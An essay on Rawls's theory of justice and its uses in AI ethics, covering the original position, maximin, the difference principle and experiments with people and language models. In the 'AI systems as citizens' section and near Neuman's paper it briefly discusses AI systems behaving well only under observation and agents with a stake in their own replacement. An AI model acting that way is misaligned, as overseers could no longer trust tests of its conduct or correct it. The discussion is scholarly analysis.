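# Rawls's justice as fairness and its use in AI ethics

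## What the theory judges: institutions, citizens and primary goods

John Rawls (1921–2002) was an American political philosopher. His theory, justice as fairness, describes how a society of free and equal citizens should arrange its main institutions. He set it out in *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), recast it in *Political Liberalism* (1993) to allow for lasting disagreement about religion and morality, and restated it in *Justice as Fairness* (2001). People who study artificial intelligence have since taken it up. *Justice and AI Fairness* (Silva, 2025) quotes two of them, Anna Katrine Jørgensen and Anders Søgaard, who write that researchers and developers have "uniformly adopted a Rawlsian definition of fairness". That is surely too strong, but AI researchers do borrow from Rawls, and much of that borrowing depends on what he meant his theory to judge.

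Rawls wrote against utilitarianism, the view that society should arrange its institutions to produce the greatest total or average well-being. He thought that refuting utilitarianism would have no effect until somebody offered a complete alternative, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*. His best-known complaint is that utilitarians fail to "take seriously the distinction between persons", because they apply a rule of choice that suits one person to a whole society. A person may sensibly accept one bad year for the sake of ten good ones, because the same person lives through all eleven. When a society makes that trade, some people get the bad year and others get the good ones.

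### Institutions as the subject of justice

Rawls designs his principles of justice only for what he calls the basic structure, which is a society's main institutions (constitution, legal system, economy, family) taken as one system that shapes people's life prospects. He holds that the right principle for anything "depends on the nature of that thing", whereas a utilitarian can apply one principle to everything from a private promise to a constitution. Churches, firms and friendships must follow the rules that a just basic structure sets, but they need not apply his principles internally.

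He gives two reasons for starting there. The first is that institutions affect people's lives deeply. They settle who has which rights, who can get what kind of work and who ends up with how much, and they also influence people's goals, attitudes and characters. The second is that people do not choose to live under them. Few people can realistically leave their society, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* points out, so staying does not count as consent. The state also enforces the rules, often with serious penalties, so citizens can fairly ask for a justification of these arrangements.

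The other reason is that fair transactions can add up to unfair conditions over time. Even if every sale, loan and bequest in a market is honest and voluntary, small advantages can pile up over a few generations until some families own a great deal and others must accept whatever terms they can get. No rule for single transactions would prevent this. Rawls calls the fairness of the surrounding conditions background justice, and he therefore gives the task of maintaining it to institutions such as taxation and public education. Individuals can then pursue their own aims without working out the distant effects of every bargain.

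### Citizens and what they need

Rawls describes the people who live under these institutions as free and equal. They are free in that they can make claims on institutions in their own right, keep the same political rights if they change their religion or outlook, and take responsibility for planning their own lives. They are equal in that each has, to a sufficient degree, the capacities needed to take part in social cooperation over a complete life. Having more talent than cooperation requires does not give anyone higher political standing.

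The capacities that matter most are the two moral powers. The first is the capacity for a sense of justice: to understand fair terms of cooperation, apply them, and act from them even at some cost to oneself. The second is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a view of the good life. From these Rawls works out what citizens need whatever their aims, and he calls the result primary goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five kinds:

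- basic rights and liberties, such as the vote and liberty of conscience;
- the freedom to move about and to choose one's own line of work;
- the powers that go with holding an office or a responsible post;
- income and wealth;
- the social bases of self-respect, meaning the public recognition that gives people a sense of their own worth.

The link to the moral powers was an important later addition. Rawls first defended the list of primary goods by saying that they are useful on any plan of life. Critics replied that some of these goods are useless on some plans. A hermit, for example, has little use for wealth. Rawls then argued instead that people need these goods to develop and use the two moral powers, whatever else they want.

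Rawls counts primary goods rather than happiness, although people presumably care about how their lives go. One reason is that some pleasures should not count towards justice. Someone may enjoy seeing others held down, and a utilitarian has to count that enjoyment along with every other pleasure. Another reason is that if justice meant equal happiness, someone with expensive tastes, who is miserable without champagne, would have a claim to more money than someone content with beer. Rawls holds citizens responsible for their ends and expects them to fit those ends to a fair share of means. Primary goods are also easier to observe. An official can check whether someone has the vote or how much she earns without comparing her inner life with her neighbour's.

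The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen accepted much of this but thought the measure wrong. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, considers a disabled man who gets less happiness from any given income than other people do. A utilitarian who wants to maximise total happiness will give him less income, while an egalitarian about happiness will give him more. Under Rawls's rule for economic inequality, his disability makes no difference to what he receives, because the rule depends only on his holdings. Sen adds that the problem extends well beyond unusual cases, since needs vary with health, climate, location, working conditions and even body size. He calls it a kind of "fetishism" to treat goods themselves as advantage, when advantage lies in the relation between goods and a person. He proposed comparing what people are able to do and be, which he called their capabilities.

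Rawls's early defence was weak. He warned that hard cases can distract moral perception by making us think about people whose fate arouses pity and anxiety. Sen answered that leaving such cases out for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake. Rawls's later reply, in *Political Liberalism*, is better. He says that he drew up the list of primary goods with capabilities in view, namely the two moral powers, and that he assumes citizens have those powers to the required minimum. When illness or accident pushes someone below that minimum, the legislature should provide health care that restores the person to full cooperation. It can decide how much to provide once it knows how common various conditions are and what treatment costs. This deals reasonably well with a broken leg or a treatable disease. It does less for a wheelchair user whose moral powers are normal, and who is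 therefore above Rawls's minimum, but who must spend a fifth of her salary on getting to work and so can buy less than a colleague on the same salary.

Rawls set aside severe and permanent disability for later, along with other matters, because he began with what he called ideal theory. He assumes that people generally comply with the chosen principles and that conditions are favourable enough for them to do so, with no famine or collapsing state. Crime and most questions about punishment therefore fall outside ideal theory. Its purpose is to establish what a just society would be like, so that reformers of existing unjust societies know what to work towards. Nonideal theory then addresses the cases that these assumptions exclude.

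Rawls justifies his theory by reflective equilibrium rather than claiming to derive it from axioms. A person starts from confident judgments, such as that slavery is unjust, and looks for general principles that would explain them. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, the person revises whichever is less secure, and continues until the principles and judgments fit together. The equilibrium is narrow if it takes in only the person's own starting beliefs, and wide if it also takes in the main rival theories. Any belief, however general or specific, can be revised. Rawls's best-known argument, in which imaginary representatives choose principles without knowing whom they represent, is one part of this process.

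### AI systems inside the basic structure

Rawls said little about technology. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Iason Gabriel, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, counts three mentions of it in *A Theory of Justice*. He nevertheless argues, in four steps, that the theory applies to some AI systems.

Gabriel argues that institutions consist of people and technology together. In a welfare office, for example, officials and software affect each other, and together they determine how the office treats claimants. Gabriel also observes that courts were already using risk scores in bail and parole decisions, public agencies were using algorithms to decide who qualified for welfare or housing, and lenders were using them to price loans.

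The third step is to check whether Rawls's two reasons apply to these cases. The effects are deep enough, since the systems help determine who loses food subsidies and who encounters the police. Background justice is also at stake, because the systems use a person's past choices to make decisions that widen or narrow their later ones. Credit scoring shows how this compounds, in an example Gabriel takes from the legal scholar Frank Pasquale. A lender who labels a borrower risky and charges more for the loan makes default more likely, whereas an engineer who studies a bridge doesn't change the bridge. Gabriel concludes that, since both reasons hold, the principles of justice that govern the basic structure also govern these systems. Their owners therefore owe the public a justification that goes beyond private advantage.

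The argument depends mostly on its first step, which seems right. If software decides in practice who receives a benefit, a fair judgment of the benefit system has to include the software. The bail example fits less neatly than the other two, because Rawls's ideal theory mostly leaves criminal justice aside. But the basic liberties include those that come with the rule of law, and biased administration of bail would violate them.

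Gabriel acknowledges that the argument does not cover every system. Search engines and recommender systems plausibly have deep effects, since they influence what people believe and even want. Whether they also affect background justice is much less clear, and Gabriel calls the attempt to extend the principles to them "somewhat inconclusive". Part of the difficulty is that Gabriel never settles whether one of Rawls's two reasons is enough or both must apply. If deep effects suffice, a large search engine belongs to the basic structure. If not, it is closer to the press, which Rawls leaves outside the basic structure but still requires to be organised in a way that protects the fair value of citizens' political liberties.

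Some writers apply Rawls's principles directly as constraints on what a machine-learning model may output. Silva calls this "too big a jump", because Rawls wrote the principles for things like constitutions. Rawls called the difference principle (roughly, that economic inequalities must benefit the least advantaged) a macro principle, not a micro one. The writers Silva criticizes also often use "worst off" to mean a race or a gender, whereas the difference principle is about groups with low income and wealth.

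None of this refutes Gabriel, whom Silva credits with arguing for the step that others skip, but it does limit what follows from his argument. The difference principle ranks whole arrangements by how the least advantaged fare under them, and each part of the best arrangement need not be the option that most benefits them when considered separately. A tax authority's fraud detector may do nothing directly for people on low incomes and still help fund the services they rely on. Gabriel writes that AI systems must make the worst-off as well off as they can, compared with alternative designs. This demand makes sense for a system considered together with the institution around it, but it makes little sense for a model alone and none for a single output.

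Silva also makes the stronger claim that Rawls's theory cannot address racist or sexist AI decisions at all. On Silva's reading, nonideal theory guides reformers toward a just society, and it may permit them to leave a particular injustice in place if removing it would set back overall progress. Silva prefers the work of Iris Marion Young, a political theorist who started from the power that some social groups hold over others. The point about priorities is fair, but the conclusion goes too far. Rawls requires officials to apply public rules impartially, and an agency whose software marks down black applicants fails that requirement whatever the difference principle implies. The theory does lack an account of how such bias arises and how people come to notice it, and Young's work offers more on both questions.

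Two cases show which systems the theory judges. The first is a national system that decides who is eligible for disability or unemployment benefits. Both of Rawls's reasons apply to it in full. It distributes income, a primary good. Claimants cannot apply elsewhere, and a wrongful refusal can lead to missed rent, then debt, then a worse credit record. Benefits also exist partly to correct what markets do over time, so the system helps maintain background justice.

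The principles apply to the scheme as a whole. Suppose one version of the software wrongly rejects three in a hundred eligible claimants and another rejects only one, but the second costs so much to run that the benefit has to fall. Under the difference principle, the choice depends on how the poorest would live under each complete scheme, including the size of the payment and the speed of appeals, so the version with the lower error rate is not automatically better. The principle does not require a caseworker to favour the poorer of two applicants. The caseworker, or the model, should apply the published rule correctly to both.

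A film recommender, by contrast, affects how people spend their evenings. Subscribers can ignore it or cancel, and repeated bad suggestions do not push them into poverty. A company may tune it to please its audience without having to show that the tuning benefits the least advantaged, though it must still obey the laws a just society would have, such as privacy laws. But the recommender also determines whose films get seen, so for independent film-makers it is closer to a market gatekeeper. If a single service came to control most of the audience, it might threaten background justice. Even then, the natural remedy would be competition law, and the company would still decide how to rank films.

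### AI systems as citizens

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, ask whether an AI could be a citizen, rather than part of the institutions that citizens live under. Most debate about the moral standing of AI centers on sentience, the capacity for felt experience such as pleasure and pain. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar start instead from Rawls's statement that having the two moral powers is necessary and sufficient for being a full and equal member of society in questions of political justice. They argue that neither power requires sentience, so an AI that felt nothing could in principle be a person in the political sense, with claims of its own. They do not think that any current system qualifies, and they expect that one would need lasting memory and stable commitments, which would probably have to be designed in deliberately.

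The sense of justice poses a difficulty for an AI because Rawls wants citizens to act from the principles, not merely in line with them, which seems to require an inner motive. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar trace this requirement to his worry about people who comply while it suits them and defect once the balance of power shifts. A commitment that holds as circumstances change rules out such people, and an AI could have one without any accompanying feeling. They add that developers could test for this commitment by placing a system sometimes in a majority and sometimes in a minority and comparing its conduct. They concede in a footnote that a system may behave differently when it recognises a test. That concession deserves more weight than they give it, because a system that behaves well only under observation closely resembles the opportunist Rawls had in mind.

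The most serious objection they consider concerns the second power. A being must have a good before it can have a view of its own good, and it is hard to see how anything could go well or badly for a being that feels nothing. An AI might write and revise a description of its aims, but on this objection it would have no good of its own to describe.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that only some theories of welfare tie it to feeling, and that Rawls's account of political personhood must not depend on a theory that reasonable citizens dispute. They give the example of an artist who lives for the work and does not care about being happy, a view of the good that Rawls would have to accept. More fundamentally, Rawls bases a citizen's claims on the ability to set and revise ends, and he denies that stronger wants create weightier claims. This is a persuasive reading of *Political Liberalism*.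 The example of the artist supports it less than they suppose, because the artist can suffer, and a reader may think that thwarting the work would be bad for the artist only for that reason. A reader who is certain that a machine without feelings cannot be a fellow citizen may also use Rawls's own method of reflective equilibrium to keep that conviction and revise the account of the person.

The paper acknowledges that option but rejects it, arguing that a society divided over AI needs a standard that does not rest on a disputed theory of mind. It also argues against giving artificial persons exactly the same rights as humans. Such beings would differ from humans in what counts as the same individual, what they need to go on existing and why they would cooperate. Sen's objection would then apply in an extreme form, because income that feeds and houses a human might buy an artificial person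 some computing time, and no index of primary goods yet provides a way to compare the two.

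## How the original position selects principles

Rawls compares rival principles for the basic structure with a thought experiment called the original position. Representatives of citizens, whom he calls the parties, meet once to agree on principles for their society. Each party acts like a trustee or guardian, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, and tries to get the best terms for one citizen. The parties take no interest in how the others do and feel no envy, so none of them would give up a gain just to stop someone else from having more. The citizens themselves need not be selfish. A citizen may care most about her children or her church, and her trustee protects her ability to act on that.

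The trustees do not know what their citizens value, so they try to secure for them both a good share of primary goods and the conditions in which people can develop and use the two moral powers.

Rawls calls the limit on the parties' knowledge the veil of ignorance. It hides each citizen's class, race, gender, talents, wealth, religion and view of the good life. It also hides particular facts about the society, such as its history, its resources and how many people follow each religion. The parties do know general facts from economics, psychology and the other sciences. They also know that resources are moderately scarce and that free people will go on disagreeing about religion and morality. Rawls wanted to avoid the unequal bargaining in John Locke's social contract, where people know who they are. Men with property can hold out for favourable terms, and everyone else may rationally give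 up the vote in order to have a government.

The parties choose from a list that Rawls takes from the history of political philosophy, rather than inventing principles or bargaining over them. The list includes several versions of utilitarianism, perfectionism (the view that society should promote human excellence), intuitionism (weighing several principles case by case), egoism and mixtures of these. It also includes Rawls's own two principles, which guarantee equal basic liberties and fair opportunities and then require economic inequalities to benefit the least advantaged. The parties compare the options two at a time until they find one they prefer to all the others, and every party must accept the result.

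### Why an imaginary agreement matters

Nobody ever made this agreement, and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract binds no one. If a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before he learned that it was valuable, that does not entitle a court to make him sell it at that price on Wednesday.

Rawls can accept this, because he uses the agreement to work out what people's existing convictions imply, not to create obligations. Most citizens of a democracy already think that nobody should get better political terms for being rich, white or Protestant. The veil turns this into a rule about what the parties may know, and their choice shows which principles fit that conviction. Dworkin himself found the device useful as a way of expressing a deeper right to equal concern and respect.

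This reply makes the argument only as strong as the convictions that go into it. Von Platz (2017), in *The Veil of Ignorance in Rawlsian Theory*, accepts that the original position can persuade people who share Rawls's starting assumptions about democratic citizenship, but that it gives no independent argument against a utilitarian or a socialist who rejects them.

### Maximin against equal odds

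Suppose the parties have narrowed the list to two options. Society U follows the principle of average utility and society J follows Rawls's principles. Each society has three groups of equal size, and the numbers measure how well life goes for the people in each group.

| | Worst position | Middle position | Best position | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society U | 2 | 40 | 60 | 34 |
| Society J | 20 | 30 | 40 | 30 |

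A party who treats the three positions as equally likely expects 34 in U and 30 in J, and so picks U. Maximin is the rule of choosing the option with the best worst outcome. A party who follows it compares only the worst outcomes, 2 in U and 20 in J, and picks J.

Rawls uses an example to show that maximin is a bad rule for most choices. One lottery pays either 0 or *n*, and a safer one pays either 1/*n* or 1. If *n* is 100, maximin selects the safer lottery because it guarantees a hundredth of a unit. At even odds, the safer lottery is worth about half a unit on average, and the other is worth 50. Raising *n* makes maximin's choice worse, since the guaranteed sum shrinks while the forgone prize grows.

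Rawls therefore defends maximin only where three conditions hold:

1. The chooser has no reliable basis for estimating probabilities.
2. The chooser cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin secures.
3. The other options have outcomes that the chooser could not accept.

Someone playing the lottery for fun has no reason to settle for a hundredth of a unit. But if she needs that much to save her life, she should play safe. The choice between societies U and J likewise depends on details the table leaves out. If 20 is enough for a free and decent life and 2 means servitude or hunger, J is the sensible choice. If people at 2 already live comfortably, the risk of choosing U may be worth taking. Rawls later said the condition about probabilities matters least, which suggests he would reject a society with servitude even if the parties knew the odds.

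The economist John Harsanyi, who had devised his own veil of ignorance in the 1950s, thought that if the parties have no reason to think one position likelier than another, they should give each the same probability. A rational person then maximises expected utility. With *n* positions of utility *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, expected utility is (*u*₁ + … + *u*ₙ)/*n*, which is the average, so the parties would choose the principle of average utility. Harsanyi also pointed out that it would be strange to live by maximin. For example, a New Yorker with a dull, badly paid job could not accept an excellent one in Chicago if he had to fly there, because the plane might crash.

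Part of this dispute depends on what the numbers in the table measure. If they are incomes, Harsanyi's rule may also select J, because extra money usually benefits the poor more than the rich. For example, if utility equals the square root of income, average utility is about 5.2 in U and 5.4 in J. Rawls and Harsanyi do disagree when the numbers already measure utility.

Rawls answers that the parties choosing a basic structure, unlike people choosing a job, choose once for whole lives and can never renegotiate. They do not know whether the citizens they represent enjoy risk, and even a keen gambler may end up in a repressive society that never lets him gamble. Rawls adds that someone who would risk her freedom of religion for a chance at more income does not understand what it is to have religious convictions.

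Rawls also has an argument that does not depend on maximin. The parties must agree in good faith, so they may accept only principles that their citizens could willingly uphold in any position. He calls the difficulty of keeping such an agreement the strains of commitment. A woman living at 2 in society U would have to support the arrangements that keep her there, on the ground that others gain more than she loses. Few people could do that without resentment. This seems the better argument, because a party who accepts equal odds must still ask whether the agreement will last. Utilitarians can reply that resentment lowers utility, so they already count it against U. They can also reply that people have long accepted sacrifices for their religion, so education might teach them to accept sacrifices for the general welfare.

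The philosopher Lara Buchak takes a position between Rawls and Harsanyi. She argues that the parties should give extra weight to worse positions without giving all the weight to the worst. Suppose, for illustration, that the weights are 1/2 for the worst position, 1/3 for the middle and 1/6 for the best. U then scores 24.3 and J scores 26.7, so the rule favours J. If the best position in U rose from 60 to 80, U would score 27.7 and the rule would favour U. Maximin would still favour J even if that position rose to a million. Buchak's rule avoids the absurd results of maximin, but the parties still have to decide how much extra weight worse positions should get.

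Even where maximin is the right rule, it does not justify all of Rawls's principles. It counts against options that put basic liberties or subsistence at risk. But a society that guaranteed both, along with fair opportunities, and then maximised average welfare would have no unacceptable positions, so Rawls needs a separate argument for preferring the difference principle to this arrangement.

### Thick and thin veils

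Harsanyi's chooser knows far more than Rawls's parties. He knows everyone's desires and circumstances, and the only thing he doesn't know is which person he will be. Philosophers call Harsanyi's veil of ignorance thin and Rawls's thick.

Rawls wants the thick veil because people's desires depend partly on the institutions they grew up with. In a segregated society, many people may want segregation to continue. Harsanyi's chooser would know about that desire and count it, whereas Rawls's parties do not know that anyone has it. Utilitarians object that nobody can judge what is good for people without knowing what they want. Von Platz observes that people disagree about how thick the veil should be because they already disagree about justice, so the veil cannot settle those disagreements.

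Rawls lifts the veil of ignorance gradually over a four-stage sequence, which starts with the choice of principles in the original position. At the second stage, delegates draw up a constitution that fits those principles, now knowing their society's resources, economic development and political culture. Legislators then make laws, knowing all the general social and economic facts but still not their own places in society. Finally, judges and officials apply the laws to particular cases with full knowledge of the facts.

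Most decisions about a piece of software belong near the end of this sequence. A benefits agency choosing between two fraud detectors needs to know how often each one wrongly accuses an honest claimant. If a thick veil hid those error rates, the agency could not compare the detectors. Von Platz points out more generally that Rawls designed his veil only for the question of justice in a democratic society, and that anyone asking about justice in a workplace or a family would need to design a different veil.

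The case for maximin also weakens at this level. An email filter makes thousands of small decisions, and its owner can adjust it next week, so it makes sense to judge it by its average performance. A music service might benefit from taking risks, since a listener loses only a few minutes to a bad suggestion and may discover a favourite band from a good one. Caution is more appropriate for a medical system whose errors can kill. An international treaty on AI comes closer to Rawls's case, because it may be hard to reverse and nobody can estimate the odds well. Even there the second condition is doubtful, since a very cautious treaty might forgo large benefits.

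A designer who uses the veil must also decide whose interests to consider behind it. Rawls's parties represent every citizen. For software that scores defendants for bail, a designer might include only the defendants, and the worst-off person would then be someone the court wrongly jails. But if the designer includes everyone the court's decisions affect, the worst-off person may be someone a released defendant attacks. Applying maximin leads to different choices in the two cases, and the rule doesn't determine which group to include.

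### An experiment with people

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested whether a veil changes the principles people choose for an AI assistant. They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies and kept 2,101 after excluding those who failed a comprehension test. Each participant harvested trees for a small bonus in a group with three computer-controlled members, whom participants in most of the studies believed were human. Some fields had many trees and others few.

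Participants chose one of two principles for the assistant. It could "collect as many trees as possible", which meant helping in the dense fields, or it could collect trees for the most disadvantaged players. Some participants knew their own field when they chose, and the rest learned it afterwards.

In four of the five studies, people behind the veil chose to help the worst-off significantly more often than people without it. The odds of that choice were 9.3 times as high in the first study, but only 2.6 and 2.2 times as high in the two largest. *How can we build human values into AI?* (Gabriel and McKee, 2023), a summary for DeepMind's website, gives approximate shares. Almost 75% of people behind the veil and almost 25% of those without it chose to help the worst-off, and the rest chose the maximising principle. These shares come from a description of a chart that also calls the gap about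 twofold, so the figure for people without the veil is uncertain. A gap of 75% to 25% would fit the first study much better than the two largest.

Gabriel and McKee overstate the pattern when they describe it as consistent across all five studies. In the fifth, participants saw charts of the outcomes, with the principles labelled only "Principle A" and "Principle B", and the veil had no significant effect. The word "disadvantaged" may therefore have contributed to the effect in the other four.

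After the harvest, Weidinger and colleagues gave each participant a new field and asked them to choose a principle for another round. Some people had gained from their first choice but would now lose by repeating it. Of these people in the second study, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off stood by that choice, against 30% of those who had made it knowing their field. Among those who had chosen to maximise the harvest, the figures were only 29% for people behind the veil and 33% for people who had known their field. Weidinger and colleagues take this as support for Rawls's view that people go on endorsing what they choose behind the veil. But people's original reasons for choosing probably explain some of the gap. Those who knew that they had a poor field and voted to help poor fields may simply have been voting for themselves, and one would expect them to switch.

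The experiment models Harsanyi's veil rather than Rawls's. Participants knew all four fields and how each principle would affect them, and the only thing they did not know was their own place. They were also playing for at most £1.50 in the harvest, so no outcome was unacceptable. The results therefore cannot show that maximin is rational under Rawls's conditions, but they do suggest that concern for the worst-off need not come from fear of risk. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitudes to risk accounted for under 7%. However, people gave those explanations after choosing, and many still helped the worst-off in the fourth study, where they knew the other players were bots.

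### Could a machine do the choosing?

People cannot really forget who they are, and some writers have wondered whether a machine would do better. Ashrafian proposes that an AI agent should write the social contract for a human society, because a designer can build the agent without the interests that people struggle to set aside. The population could then choose and change the agent's algorithm.

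This conflicts with Rawls's idea that the terms of cooperation come from the people who cooperate. These people have the two moral powers and must live under the terms, and current AI agents are not free and equal members of society. Letting people change the algorithm does not help much, because they would have to make their changes from behind a veil of ignorance to keep them impartial, and they could then choose the principles directly.

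The parties in the original position are imaginary, and Rawls says that anyone can enter it at any time by reasoning within its limits. Using a program to work out how the poorest would live under each option would be no more objectionable than having an economist do it. But the program could not settle which convictions the thought experiment should express, and a recommendation from it would not mean that citizens had accepted the principles.

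Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, wants language models to serve only as advisers. A rich person behind the veil of ignorance still has a lifetime's experience of being rich, whereas a model has no class, race or childhood to set aside and has learned from the writing of a great many people. Neuman suggests that a model might approach the impartiality Rawls sought by combining identities rather than removing them, in a "view from everywhere".

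Neuman admits that a model could sound impartial for other reasons. It might be averaging its training text, repeating the outlook of educated English-speaking institutions, or using phrases about fairness that its developers rewarded. To tell these apart, Neuman proposes giving models invented groups such as the "Orins" and "Belans", or reversing which familiar group is worst off, and checking whether the model's answers depend on which group is actually disadvantaged. Neuman announces data in the abstract, but the draft only describes such tests.

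A language model with no social position of its own resembles Harsanyi's chooser more than Rawls's parties. Lacking a social position removes one source of bias, but another remains because the model's training text is full of desires and opinions that people formed under existing institutions. Rawls made the veil of ignorance thick to exclude those desires and opinions.

Early experiments also give little sign that AI models would agree on a single view of justice. In *Fairness Behind the Veil*, a 2025 workshop poster, Dong, Ma and colleagues asked four open models to choose a society without knowing whether they would have its high or its low income. All four avoided the most unequal society, which paid $100,000 or $10,000 and had the highest average. The model phi4 always chose complete equality at $40,000, as maximin requires, while gemma3 and qwen3 preferred moderate inequality. When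 the researchers added social mobility to the options, phi4 chose equal incomes with high mobility all 100 times. Mobility means nothing where everyone earns the same, which suggests that phi4 was responding to attractive words rather than reasoning about justice.

Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, had groups of AI agents repeat a well-known experiment by the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer. In the original, human groups had to agree on a principle for distributing income before they learned their own income class. They most often chose to maximise average income while guaranteeing a minimum, an option that Weidinger and colleagues did not offer. The AI groups converged on the same principle much more heavily, but their choices varied with the underlying model and with the language in which the researchers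 described each agent's persona. Anyone who wanted to use AI agents as impartial choosers would have to pick a model and a language, and could influence the result by doing so.

Neuman adds that a model may not stay disinterested. A chatbot loses nothing when taxes rise, but an agent with lasting goals and a role in a company could gain or lose from a decision about its own budget or replacement. Neuman suggests that a veil of ignorance for such an agent would have to hide whether it would be a human or a machine.

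## The two principles and their order of priority

Rawls reworded his two principles several times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the final version, from *Justice as Fairness*, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Each person has the same claim, which nobody can take or sign away, to a fully adequate scheme of equal basic liberties that is compatible with the same scheme for everyone else.
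2. Social and economic inequalities must meet two conditions. They must (a) attach to positions that everyone can compete for under fair equality of opportunity, and (b) work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society.

Condition (b) is the difference principle. The first principle applies mainly to the constitution and the second mainly to economic law.

Rawls specifies the basic liberties in a list. It includes freedom of thought and conscience, freedom of speech and association, the right to vote and hold office, the freedom and integrity of the person, the right to hold personal property, and the protections of the rule of law, such as due process and freedom from arbitrary arrest. Rawls leaves out the right to own factories and other means of production, as well as unlimited freedom of contract, so a just society may restrict either for economic reasons.

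### Lexical priority

Rawls ranks the principles in lexical order, named after the way a dictionary orders words. The second letter of a word affects its place only among words that share a first letter. In the same way, the difference principle applies only among arrangements that already secure the basic liberties and fair opportunity. No gain in income makes up for a loss of basic liberty, and a government may restrict one basic liberty only to protect the system of liberties as a whole. For example, a country with a military draft may not exempt university students on the ground that educated workers raise output.

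Rawls later put a requirement to meet basic needs ahead of the first principle, because people who are starving or illiterate cannot make much use of their rights. He also thought the priority of liberty holds only in reasonably favourable conditions.

Rawls gives the political liberties an extra guarantee that the other basic liberties lack, which he calls their fair value. Citizens with similar ability and motivation should have similar chances of winning office and influencing elections, however rich or poor they are. An equal right to vote does not achieve this if wealthy donors decide who can afford to run. Rawls therefore wanted public funding of elections, limits on campaign contributions and roughly equal access to the media.

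Limits on campaign money also restrict what donors can pay to say, and the ranking doesn't help resolve this conflict. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out that Rawls has no rule for conflicts between basic liberties. Hate speech raises the same problem, since freedom of speech conflicts with personal security. Rawls replied that citizens should ask how much each liberty matters, in the case at hand, to the development and use of the two moral powers. This question focuses the debate, but reasonable people will still answer it differently, and courts and legislatures will have to decide.

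Fair equality of opportunity requires that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever class they come from. This demands more than employers hiring the best-qualified applicant regardless of race, sex or family. Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, cite the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a society where any child may compete to become a warrior, but only the children of warriors get enough food and training to win. Similarly, if talent and motivation are evenly distributed across classes, about a quarter of judges should come from the poorest quarter of families and about a quarter from the richest. If most judges come from the richest quarter, opportunity is unequal even if no selection panel has treated a candidate unfairly. The remedy is mainly to provide good schools for poorer children,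 long before they apply for jobs.

### Comparing economies

The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the difference principle with four possible economies. The figures are average lifetime income, and the last column assumes that the three groups are the same size.

| Economy | Least advantaged | Middle group | Most advantaged | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
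| B | 12,000 | 30,000 | 80,000 | 40,667 |
| C | 30,000 | 90,000 | 150,000 | 90,000 |
| D | 20,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 206,667 |

The difference principle selects C, where the poorest group has 30,000. Everyone in C is better off than under the complete equality of A, so the principle does not favour equality for its own sake. Someone who wants the highest average will choose D. So will someone who wants the highest average with a guaranteed minimum of 15,000, since the poorest in D get 20,000. The rule with a guaranteed minimum, combined with Rawls's other principles, is restricted utility, which Rawls regarded as the strongest rival to his own view. If the minimum is high enough, such as 25,000, restricted utility also selects C.

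In another economy, E, the poorest group gets 35,000 but some citizens cannot vote. E would be better than C if only the poorest group's income mattered. But the first principle rules E out before anyone compares incomes, and would do so even if the poorest group got a million.

The difference principle ranks C above D only if the government in D has no workable way to tax the rich and lift the poorest above 30,000, perhaps because the people who produce the extra wealth would stop producing it. If such a tax were workable, D with that tax would be a fifth lawful option, and the principle would rank it above C. This condition makes rejecting D less extravagant than it may seem when the richest group loses 350,000 so that the poorest can gain 10,000.

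"Least advantaged" refers to a group rather than the single worst-off person, as *Who are the least advantaged?* (2006) points out. Rawls suggests, for example, unskilled workers or everyone with less than half the median income and wealth.

### The argument from reciprocity

Rawls's later work does not support the claim, often made in writing on AI, that he derives the difference principle from maximin. He uses maximin to argue against average utility. Under restricted utility, the parties could accept every outcome, so he argues against it by appealing to reciprocity, the idea that cooperation should benefit everyone who takes part.

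Otsuka (2025) sets out the argument in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*. The parties start from an equal division because they represent free and equal citizens. Very high taxes keep incomes equal but leave people little incentive to train or work hard, so everyone is poor. As the government lowers taxes, both the better-off and the worse-off gain, up to the point where the worse-off have as much as they can get. Beyond that point, further tax cuts benefit the better-off at the expense of the worse-off. Rawls thinks the better-off show respect for reciprocity by agreeing to stop cutting taxes at that point.

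Otsuka objects that this depends on moving through the options in small steps from high taxes to low ones. The parties can instead compare equality directly with any other arrangement. In the table, C and D both give every group more than A does, so both pass if reciprocity means only that everyone gains compared with equality. The poorest get less under D than under C and everyone else gets more, so a move in either direction harms someone.

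The objection succeeds against that version of the argument. Rawls needs a reason to give more weight to the complaint of the people at the bottom, and mutual advantage does not supply one. Otsuka looks for one by comparing how each actual person fares with how that person would have fared under another arrangement. Rawls offers a more practical reason: the difference principle requires less of the rich than restricted utility requires of the poor. People living on the minimum in D may suspect that society has sacrificed them to make the rich richer, and may withdraw from public life. Citizens would also quarrel over where to set the minimum. These claims are plausible but empirical, and a generous minimum might avoid most of the resentment.

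*Choosing Justice* (1992), by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, describes experiments in which groups of five students in the United States, Canada and Poland discussed and chose a rule for distributing income. They could maximise the lowest income, the average, the average with a guaranteed minimum, or the average with a limit on the gap between top and bottom. Once a group had agreed, the experimenters randomly assigned its members to income classes, which determined how much real money each person received. Of 81 groups, 63 chose the average with a guaranteed minimum, ten chose the plain average, seven chose the limit on the gap, and only one chose to maximise the lowest income. Deck and colleagues repeated this work with AI agents.

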